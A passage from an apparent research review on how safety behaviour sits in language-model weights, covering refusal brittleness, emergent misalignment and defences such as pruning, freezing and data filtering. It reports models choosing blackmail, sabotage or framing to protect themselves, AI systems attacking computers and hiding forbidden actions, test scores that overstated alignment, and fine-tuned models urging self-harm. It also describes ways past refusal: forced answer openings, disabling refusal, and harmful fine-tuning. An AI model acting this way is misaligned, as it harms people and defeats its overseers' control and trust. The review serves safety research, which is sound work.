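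The description of refusal as "a few tokens deep" fits the other models less well, because their refusal extends further into an answer. Qwen2.5-14B scores only 0.17 with a forced start but 0.64 when refusal is also disabled, so most of its resistance comes after the opening. The gap between the two scores is almost as large in Qwen2.5-32B. In Olmo 3, the gap grows from almost nothing after SFT to 0.36 after DPO, then shrinks to 0.17 after RL.

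DPO therefore seems to have partly repaired the weakness in Olmo 3, and the dual-objective method from 2025 targets it more directly. Such repairs can use the model's harmfulness signal, since Chua and colleagues found that it returns once a model has begun a harmful answer, even if a disguised request hid it at first.

Making refusal last longer in an answer doesn't make it hard to disable, though. Qwen2.5-14B resists a forced start far better than Llama does, but its score still reaches 0.64 when refusal is disabled. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that safety can appear to sit in particular layers or tokens while the model remains vulnerable to changes elsewhere. A developer who strengthens the first ten words of an answer may only shift the vulnerability to another part of the model or the answer.

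Neither account fully explains the effect of long transcripts, which don't change the weights or force the response to open a certain way. Llama's score, mentioned at the start, rose gradually to a peak of 0.46 as Orgad and colleagues lengthened the transcript. Qwen2.5-14B's rose more slowly, to 0.29. The gradual rise fits a weakening gate signal better than an on-off switch. Removing the harmful-response weights didn't reliably lower Llama's score in these tests. At one intermediate length, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the unpruned one 0.22.

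### Is compression to blame?

Compression and brittleness occur in the same models. One might cause the other, refusal training might cause both, or they might be unrelated.

Compression might explain why safety fine-tuning is brittle. If a model's harmful answers depend on a few weights that it hardly uses for anything else, a small change may be enough to bring them all back at once. In that case, brittleness should appear along with compression and increase with it.

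The results mostly go against the idea that compression weakens refusal. Olmo 3 after SFT is the clearest case. It has a working refusal gate and little compression beyond refusal, yet it is brittle, scoring about 0.6 in both tests. When compression increased sharply after DPO, the forced-start score fell by half. In five of the seven aligned checkpoints, pruning still works well with refusal disabled. Those five average 0.34 under a forced start, and the other two average about 0.65. One of those two is Mistral, which had no proper safeguard to lose, so the averages exaggerate the contrast, but they still don't support the idea.

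It's also not obvious why compression would make safeguards brittle. The compressed weights help the model write harmful answers, so concentrating them makes those answers easier to remove. The refusal weights stop the model from giving those answers, and in 2024 Wei and colleagues explained brittleness by how few refusal weights there are.

It is more plausible that refusal training produces both the gate and the separable group of weights. Training pushes the model to stop giving harmful answers in ordinary conversations without losing anything useful. A gate is an easy way to do this, and the same pressure could, as a by-product, tie harmful answers to those weights. If so, both should appear in models trained to refuse and be absent from other models, and they should involve the same subjects.

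Two earlier results are consistent with this. Compression beyond refusal is strongest in the models that went through full safety training. Pruning the harmful-response weights also makes Llama refuse harmless questions about money, a subject where it has learned to decline some requests.

A simple version of this explanation does not fit the timing well. Olmo 3 had its brittle gate after SFT, but most of the compression appeared only after DPO. Compression, the deeper change, may need more optimisation, as in Orgad and colleagues' two-stage account, or the two effects may come from different parts of the training.

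Compression or brittleness can change while the other stays about the same, as we would expect if they were independent. With refusal disabled, pruning works about equally well on Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, but before pruning, a forced start gets harmful answers from Llama far more easily than from Qwen. During Olmo 3's RL stage, the forced-start score rose while compression hardly changed. With refusal disabled, every checkpoint readily writes harmful answers, however compressed its harmful-generation circuits are.

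These comparisons show that the amount of compression is a poor predictor of how brittle a model is. Refusal training could still have started both, since two effects of the same training can vary in strength independently. The best interpretation for now is that compression doesn't cause brittleness and that refusal training probably contributes to both, though the second claim is much less certain. The evidence comes from seven checkpoints, three of which are successive versions of one model.

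This comparison leaves out brittleness to fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples undid refusal in all six of their models, so results with that many examples can't show which model is more resistant. With fewer examples, the models differed in how much training it took to undo refusal. Plotting pruning curves for the same six models would show whether the more compressed ones lose refusal with less fine-tuning. The matched models proposed earlier, which differ only in their safety data, would provide a better test if researchers measured both brittleness and separability in each one.

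### Training that reaches further than its examples

Recent work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some reason to think that alignment training can do more than produce a better or worse gate. The work concerns a different failure, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful that nobody asked for.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could protect itself or its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and contained no examples of a model using tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

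Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

Another set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model takes no action and is under no threat, so the examples are quite unlike the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Another Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

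Training on the advice also improved results on a broader set of alignment tests, but the gains from training directly on the dilemmas did not carry over to such tests. Direct training can raise a test score more than it improves the behaviour the test is meant to measure, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained that model on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

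Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of which were about the test scenarios. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents of this kind between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The effect of alignment examples therefore seems to depend on what the model has already learned about itself. This is another reason to be careful about attributing everything that changes during a training stage, such as DPO in Olmo 3, to that stage alone.

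These results show that alignment can extend to situations unlike its training examples, but they don't show whether it also becomes harder to undo. Kutasov and colleagues did not report forced-start or refusal-disabled tests of the models trained on advice. A model that shows excellent judgement in a dilemma might still comply with harmful requests after someone tampers with it. The researchers also say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do harm that their tests don't detect.

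Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about how far such training usually extends. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The December post sets out research priorities rather than experimental results, but it draws on investigations of real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5.

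The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Plain demonstrations generalised poorly in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments too, and the successes came from particular kinds of data that took many attempts to find. Poor generalisation may be the usual result, and good generalisation may be something developers can achieve with effort but can't yet predict.

Neither source measures weights, so it remains unclear whether alignment that generalises well works through a refusal mechanism that responds to more situations or through a change in the circuits that generate harmful content. Researchers could test this by training one copy of an open model on demonstrations of good behaviour and another on advice that explains the reasons for it. They could then disable refusal in both copies and compare their harmful answers and pruning curves.

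## Emergent misalignment and shared weights

Some narrow fine-tuning can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, as well as comply with requests it used to decline. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes gave malicious answers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues recount in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models trained this way have encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a version of Betley and colleagues' study in 2026.

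Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusal because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. On the questions they featured most prominently, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' LessWrong post, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, objected that nobody had explained how those questions were chosen.

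Turner and colleagues made the effect much easier to study in small models. Earlier small models had given misaligned answers 6 percent of the time and coherent answers 69 percent of the time. The team trained models on three new datasets of bad advice, and these gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a model with half a billion parameters.

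### Why compression seemed to predict it

Orgad and colleagues found that models use some of the same weights to generate different kinds of harmful content, so removing the weights used for malware also impairs a model's ability to generate hate speech. This made it reasonable to expect that training on one kind of harmful content would strengthen the others through the shared weights.

A short calculation shows how this could work. Let g_A and g_B be a weight's gradients for the losses on two harms, A and B. One small training step on harm A changes the weight by −η g_A, where η is the step size. The loss on harm B then changes by about

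ΔL_B ≈ −η Σ g_A g_B,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Suppose a model has three weights, with gradients (2, 1, 0) for harm A and (2, 0, 1) for harm B. The sum is 4, so the step lowers the loss on B by 4η, nearly as much as the 5η by which it lowers the loss on A. If the two harms used entirely different weights, the sum would be zero and B would not change.

The gradients also need to have the same sign, and they do for shared harmful-response weights. Such a weight has a negative importance score, W × g, for both harms. Since W is the same in both scores, g_A and g_B must have the same sign, so the weight adds a positive amount to the sum.

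However, the sum also includes billions of other weights, and the harmful-response weights, at one in 100,000, need not dominate it. The argument also assumes that the same weights are involved in two rather different behaviours. The harmful-response weights were identified using answers to openly harmful requests, whereas the training data for emergent misalignment contain bad answers to innocent questions.

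### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues tested the idea on their three main aligned models, using Turner and colleagues' datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. They left out insecure code because, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, it produces emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 of the 6,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used B-TAP to find the weights that supported these answers and removed them from the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice. Pruning first is more informative because it tests whether the misbehaviour spreads at all without those weights, while pruning afterwards might only block misbehaviour that the model had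 already learned.

To measure how far the misalignment spread, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions in two formats and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and if a separate check found that it fell outside the training domain. Without that check, a model trained on risky financial advice would count as broadly misaligned for recommending a gamble to someone who wanted to make money quickly, even though it was trained to give that kind of advice.

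Pruning reduced emergent misalignment when the pruned weights were identified using the same domain as the fine-tuning data. In most cases, pruning weights identified using one domain also reduced it after fine-tuning on another. Pruning random weights of similar size did not. In one example, a user told a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that they had had enough of their husband. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy.

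Pruned models learned to give bad medical advice about as well as unpruned ones, but were less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Their better behaviour therefore wasn't due to a failure to learn the bad advice. The researchers tested this by giving the fine-tuned models the 1,000 prompts they had used to find the weights, where pruning should have the greatest effect. A judge rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the trained behaviour. Models without fine-tuning averaged at most 0.54. Fine-tuned models scored high, with almost no difference between pruned and unpruned ones.

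This is good evidence that the deleted weights help the behaviour spread, but the measure has weaknesses. A pruned model that rambled, or that turned every conversation to medicine, would also show less emergent misalignment on this measure. Rambling doesn't seem to explain the examples that Orgad and colleagues print, where the pruned models' coherence scores are all above 86 out of 100. The cut-offs also matter, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates shift substantially when another judge or threshold is applied to the same answers.

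Pruning also had side effects in some cases. Removing the weights for extreme sports made Qwen2.5-14B significantly worse at coding. Orgad and colleagues think this may be due to the settings they chose.

In all three models, the sets of weights for the three domains overlapped more with one another than with the weights for trivia. But all three datasets teach a model to give harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question, so the common weights may support bad advice specifically. Adding a dataset in a different form, such as insecure code in a coding model, would show whether the sharing extends beyond bad advice.

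### Removing the harmful-response weights instead

If compression of harmful generation causes emergent misalignment, removing the harmful-response weights should prevent much of it. Orgad and colleagues removed those weights and then fine-tuned the models on each kind of bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they removed the weights identified using bad advice. In the main text, they describe this as no reduction.

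The number of weights doesn't seem to explain the difference. For Llama's sports and financial data, B-TAP had the same settings as in the search for harmful-response weights. In other cases it had up to 2.5 times as many candidates, which could explain part of its advantage there.

The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on largely different weights. This makes sense if harmful-response weights mainly support answers that a model would normally refuse, as the financial-advice test tentatively suggested. A model has no reason to refuse a user who says they are bored. Betley and colleagues had also concluded that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are distinct. Still, several sets of weights may be able to support the same behaviour, so the experiment doesn't rule out every connection.

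Emergent misalignment also probably doesn't require alignment training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in models that had never had safety training. If alignment training causes the compression of harmful generation, those models should have had little compression to spread the misbehaviour. Pretraining might already have concentrated the relevant weights, but then alignment training would not be the cause. Orgad and colleagues pruned only aligned models in this experiment, so their results don't show whether alignment made these weights more separable. Repeating the experiment on Llama's base model would help to find out.

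### How the claim changed

According to the first version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, from April 2026, harmful abilities share a compressed set of weights, so fine-tuning that engages the set in one domain can trigger misbehaviour in many. The abstract states that "this compression explains emergent misalignment", and the discussion calls emergent misalignment a direct consequence of compression.

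The paper's evidence was that pruning weights identified in a narrow domain substantially reduced emergent misalignment. But those weights were identified using bad advice, while the evidence for compression came from weights identified using harmful requests. The abstract called both sets "harm-generation weights", which made them look like a single mechanism.

In the revision, Orgad and colleagues call emergent misalignment "another, distinct alignment failure". They now claim that a sparse set of weights contributes to it, that different fine-tuning domains share many of these weights, and that the spread of misbehaviour relies "in part" on this sharing. They keep the claim that different kinds of bad advice share weights, but drop the claim that compressed harmful generation causes the spread. The revision also includes the check that pruned models still learn the narrow behaviour.

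Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had already cited the earlier claim. Their paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how training, data and the original model affect emergent misalignment. Their conference slides list compression, persona features and feature superposition as existing explanations, and cite the April title.

### Personas learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on bad examples activates a persona already present in the model. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was especially effective at controlling emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. In some cases the researchers could use the feature to detect misalignment before it appeared in sampled answers.

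This explains why the misbehaviour is so broad. A villain in a story gives bad advice about both medicine and money, so a model that has learned to write villains can write in that character on any subject. The training examples only need to make that character more likely.

Later work supports the account in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehavior. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

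When researchers find a feature in a misaligned model, the fine-tuning might have created it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then tests their effects against those of random directions. This is stronger evidence that the persona existed before the fine-tuning than finding it afterward would be.

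Personas and shared weights could be parts of the same explanation. Orgad and colleagues suggested in April that the weights they found might be the physical basis of the persona features. One could test this by removing the bad-advice weights from a model and then strengthening its toxic persona feature. If the model still misbehaved broadly, the weights would probably affect how training activates the persona. If it didn't, they would probably help produce the persona's behaviour.

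These changes may not be stable. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples also seemed to erase it almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. They conclude that existing studies provide only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

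### A general solution that is easier to learn

The persona account explains how a model could generalise broadly, but not why training would favour that over learning only the narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compare the two outcomes. A model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but training it to do so requires an extra penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that the general solution achieves a lower training loss than the narrow one for weight changes of the same overall size. The general solution is also more robust to disturbances to the weights.

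Training therefore tends to find the general solution first, much as someone fitting a curve might settle on a simple line that also covers points outside the data. Soligo and colleagues point out that experts in a survey registered before the results came out failed to predict emergent misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate schedule, which might lead training to a different endpoint. They found no strong run that kept a model better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. One would expect this if the general solution is hard to avoid, but they acknowledge that they may not have reached any meaningfully different solutions.

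This account fits the pruning results well. If several domains share weights, one small change to those weights can produce bad advice in all of them. Without the shared weights, the general solution should require a larger change, and training may then produce the narrow one instead. The pruned models did learn the bad advice while generalizing it less to other domains. A proper test of the explanation would compare the losses of the narrow and general solutions before and after pruning.

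### Overlapping features

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment by how a model stores features. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens the features with similar directions.

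Suppose training shifts the activations by an amount ε along a direction **t**, the feature it is meant to teach. If a harmful feature has the direction **h**, and both vectors have length 1, its strength changes by

Δs = ε (**t** · **h**).

If the two directions have a dot product of 0.3, a shift of 2 along one raises the harmful feature by 0.6, even if no training example contains that feature. If the directions were at right angles, the harmful feature would not change. The calculation resembles the earlier one for shared weights, but here the overlap is between directions in the activations.

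Minegishi and colleagues tested this in five models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Features linked to data that cause emergent misalignment were closer to harmful features than features linked to data that don't. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent, substantially more than removing examples at random and more than removing examples chosen by a language model.

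The filtering result shows that closeness between features helps with prediction, but not that superposition is the cause. Bad medical advice and malicious behaviour might have nearby features because they are related in meaning, rather than because the model lacks room to store them separately. A persona that includes both would produce the same pattern.

These accounts are compatible. A persona could be the general solution, and overlapping features or shared weights could make it easy to learn. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. The explanations are hard to test against each other, partly because the studies use different models, data and measures.

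### A different kind of compression in reward models

The reward-model study mentioned earlier, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), uses "compression" to mean a shrinking angle between activations. Puri and Prakash trained the reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. They also trained ordinary language models on the same data, and trained a control reward model to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers.

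The table shows their results for models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the angle at the last token of the answer and tested preferences on 799 new pairs from eight domains.

| Model and training | Angle between harmful and sound answers | Preferred the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, harmful preferences | 27.6° → 3.5° | 0% → 88% or more |
| Reward model, politeness control | 27.6° → about 4° | 0% → 10% |
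| Language model, SFT on harmful answers | 19.0° → 8–9° | 25% → 54–56% |
| Language model, DPO on harmful preferences | 19.0° → 51–56° | 25% → 67–71% |

The control showed that a smaller angle isn't enough to produce the preference. It isn't necessary either, because in the language model experiments DPO made the model prefer harmful answers in most pairs while moving the two kinds of answer further apart.

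The preference did not guarantee bad behaviour either. Puri and Prakash tested the language models on the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Between 1.2 and 8 percent of answers were misaligned after SFT, and none of 800 were after DPO.

The two kinds of compression could change in opposite directions. DPO made harmful generation more separable in Olmo 3, but it widened the angle in Puri and Prakash's language models, which by their definition is the opposite of compression.

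## Using located weights as a safeguard

If a model's harmful answers depend on a small set of weights, a developer could delete those weights before releasing the model. If its refusals depend on certain layers, a company that sells fine-tuning could keep customers' training from changing them. Researchers have tried both. Others have tried to control, during training, where a model stores dangerous knowledge or whether it learns it at all.

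### Deleting harmful-response weights before release

People often fine-tune a model after its release, so deleting weights is a useful safeguard only if the effect survives further training. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned copies of their three main models on Dolly, the ordinary instruction data that had weakened the unpruned models' safeguards. They then gave each copy plain harmful requests from HEx-PHI. The "before" scores in the table come from the English requests in their translation experiment.

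| Model | Unpruned, before → after Dolly | Pruned, before → after Dolly | Final score, pruned against unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 | 88.0% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 | 59.4% lower |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 | 31.8% lower |

The pruned copy ended with the lower score in all three models, but the relative benefit of pruning was smallest in the largest model. In Llama, fine-tuning raised the unpruned copy's score by 0.27 and the pruned copy's by only 0.03. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the pruned copy's score by 0.14, about as much as the unpruned copy's 0.13. Pruning therefore did not make the Qwen model more resistant to fine-tuning, and its pruned copy finished lower because it had started lower.

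Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend with size, and the result for the largest model varied a lot between runs. The researchers also didn't search for the pruning settings that best protect each model. Still, developers deploy models far larger than these, so the direction of the results is discouraging.

Pruning offers little protection against people who can retrain the model, since training on 30 harmful examples restored most of the lost ability. It works better when attackers can only send prompts. When Orgad and colleagues combined translated requests with a role-play instruction, the unpruned models averaged between 0.15 and 0.34, and the pruned models averaged 0.002 or less. A company that keeps its weights private might therefore benefit from pruning, if it could accept side effects such as pruned Llama's refusal of most harmless financial questions.

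Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". They say a practical version would have to work on larger models, avoid damaging neighbouring subjects and fit into existing alignment training.

### A pruning method designed for safety

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could do its job alone. They propose that aligned models also contain "unsafe tickets", subnetworks left over from pretraining that produce harmful output. They also propose that removing these makes a model safer without retraining.

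Their method first collects the target model's own answers to a range of prompts and uses a safety classifier to sort them into safe and unsafe. It then scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it while the model writes its answer. Each weight gets one score for unsafe answers and one for safe answers, and the method compares them as a ratio:

I = S(unsafe) / [S(safe) + ε],

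where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With invented numbers, a weight that scores 0.6 on unsafe answers and 0.2 on safe ones has a ratio of about 3. Another that scores 6.0 and 5.0 has a ratio of only 1.2, so the method would prefer to remove the first, even though the second is much more active.

This calculation needs no gradients, so it uses much less memory. But unlike B-TAP's signed score, it doesn't show whether an active weight helps or hinders a harmful answer.

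The method ranks the model's components by their highest-scoring weights, removes 10 percent of the weights in a chosen component, then recalculates and repeats until it has removed 3 percent of the model. That is about 3,000 times the largest fraction that Orgad and colleagues removed. Another version, called beam search, uses more compute to try several sequences of removals and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely while preserving safe ones.

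The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Usefulness is a score out of 10 on a standard test of conversation.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Further DPO training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Long safety instructions in every prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3 percent in one step | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
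| Pruning step by step, with beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Removing the weights gradually matters, because removing the same share at once ruined the model. A simpler version of the method, without beam search, took under eight minutes and lowered unsafe answers to 1.67 percent. With beam search, unsafe answers fell from 24.2 to 4.33 percent on a Mistral model with 12 billion weights, and from 15.8 to 3.83 percent on one with 23 billion.

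Si and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. That is generous for the 7B model, which lost almost a point out of 10 and refused twice as many harmless requests. The two larger models also lost about a point, but their refusals of harmless requests rose less, to around 25 percent.

The pruning probably strengthened the model's refusal gate rather than removing a harmful subnetwork. After pruning, the 7B model refused 93.2 percent of harmful requests, up from 55.7 percent. It also assigned a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher probability to typical refusals. Orgad and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a later version of this model, where most of pruning's effect disappeared once they disabled refusal.

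In Si and colleagues' main experiments, pruning reduced the success rates of four automated methods of getting past refusal with hostile prompts from 46–54 percent to 1–22 percent. These experiments did not test the model with refusal disabled or after later fine-tuning. For a lightly aligned model that users can only prompt, this kind of pruning may be an easy way to add caution.

### Freezing the weights behind refusal

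Freezing leaves chosen weights unchanged while the rest of the model trains. It is useful only when a provider runs the training for its customers, because someone with their own copy of the model can unfreeze those weights.

In their 2024 study of Llama-2-7b-chat, Wei and colleagues ranked the weights by their importance for refusal, froze the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse after this fine-tuning.

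| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights during fine-tuning did not preserve refusal, even though deleting 3 percent had been enough to disable it. Freezing helped substantially only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, and even then the model failed to refuse almost a quarter of the requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. They again counted refusals by looking for stock refusal phrases.

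In their 2026 fine-tuning study, Lee and colleagues tried a more targeted version. For each of six models, they had already found the depth at which copying in the original model's activations restored refusal after harmful training. They then froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples.

Refusal of harmful requests fell from above 90 percent in every model to between 0 and 3 percent. The result did not depend on the fine-tuning method, since training all the unfrozen weights of Llama directly had much the same result. Lee and colleagues also tested an earlier freezing defence on four other models, at the layers its developers had recommended. Refusal rates ended between 0 and 19 percent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. The earlier defence had looked successful because its developers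 tested it on ordinary instructions and hidden triggers, not on openly harmful examples.

Freezing did reduce harm in a way that refusal counts don't measure. A safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models. In OLMo 2 13B, the unsafe share fell from around 90 percent to between 23 and 63 percent, depending on the training run, but in Llama it was still about 90 percent. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe without refusing rose from 7 to 30 percent, and two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

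Freezing also helped when the training data contained only a little harmful material. With 5 harmful examples among 100, the frozen Llama model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and learned its intended task. With 15, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. A provider could therefore use freezing to protect customers whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but not to stop a customer who deliberately includes more.

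### Why finding a behaviour does not protect it

Copying in activations and freezing layers test different things, as a toy example shows. Suppose the lower layers of a model compute a signal s that a request is harmful, the upper layers multiply it by a factor w, and the model refuses when s × w is greater than 1. At first s is 2 and w is 1, so the model refuses.

Harmful training then lowers s to 0.5, and the model complies. If researchers copy in the original lower-layer activations, s returns to 2 and the model refuses again. Even so, freezing the lower layers would not reliably protect refusal, because repeating the harmful training can lower w to 0.4 instead. The product is then 0.8, and the model complies.

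The copying experiment correctly identified where the first round of training had done damage, but it couldn't show where a second round would do damage once training could no longer change that place. Refusal needs every step from recognising the request to writing the reply. Training can break it by disrupting any one of these steps, so a defence has to protect them all.

Lee and colleagues observed this kind of shift. When they trained Llama without freezing any layers, copying in activations restored refusal from layer 15 onwards. When they froze the first 18 layers and repeated the training, copying in activations didn't restore refusal until layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, refusal returned between two and nine layers above the frozen part. Even when training could change only the last layer or two, four of the six models ended up refusing at most 13 percent of harmful requests.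 The two OLMo 2 models still refused between 33 and 96 percent, so how well freezing preserves refusal depends partly on the model.

Deletion has the opposite weakness. It works if the model has only one way to write harmful answers, but training can strengthen another.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after harmful training by removing the two directions that accounted for most of the change in the weights. This restored the refusal rate to between 76 and 100 percent in four models, whereas removing two random directions never raised it above 26 percent.

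In Llama, the repair at first recovered 99 percent of the original refusal rate. But recovery fell to 35 percent when the harmful training ran for longer, as an attacker's could, and to zero when the researchers designed the training to defeat the repair.

Lee and colleagues used these failures to draw up five checks for any defence that relies on knowing where a behaviour is located in a model. The last column shows how they apply to pruning the weights that generate harmful responses.

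| Check | What happened in Lee and colleagues' tests | Pruning harmful-response weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defence | Refusal fell to zero under both freezing and repair | Fails a weaker test, since 30 harmful examples largely undo it |
| Report the range over which it works | Freezing in Llama held at 5 harmful examples and failed by 100 | Known for one ordinary dataset and one small harmful one |
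| Measure refusals of harmless requests | One repair restored refusal to 98 percent but also refused 66 percent of harmless requests | Poor in Llama, which refuses most harmless financial questions |
| Compare with a matched control | Against attackers who knew the defence, a targeted repair did no better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount | Passes, since deleting random weights of similar size has almost no effect |
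| Give the defender a warning sign | A detector caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs | None proposed |

Pruning passes the matched control, the most important check for a scientific claim, but does badly on the checks that matter most for a defence. Weights can therefore be causally important in a model and still be a poor place to defend it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

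Pruning, freezing and repair all start with a model that already has the dangerous ability. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tests this approach for hazardous biology and argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

A few examples can restore a suppressed ability, but they can't supply a large body of facts that the model never learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning better than models that had learned the material and then gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Several leading developers now filter their pretraining data.

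The main drawback is that filtering discards useful text. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). At those rates, a filter discards about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones it catches. The filter removed more than 8 percent of the training data.

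A looser filter would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues argue that this trade-off gets worse as models grow, because the training dataset grows too, and a filter that misses a fixed share of bad documents lets more of them through. They cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models get larger.

### Storing knowledge where it can be removed

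Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking, keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it. Before pretraining, the developer sets aside a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In their largest experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Call these dedicated weights D and all the others R. Training then follows three rules:

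- On text labelled dangerous, the model makes its predictions with all its weights, but training updates only D.
- On text labelled safe, the model works with D set to zero, so R learns to manage without it.
- On text with no clear label, the model trains normally and updates both.

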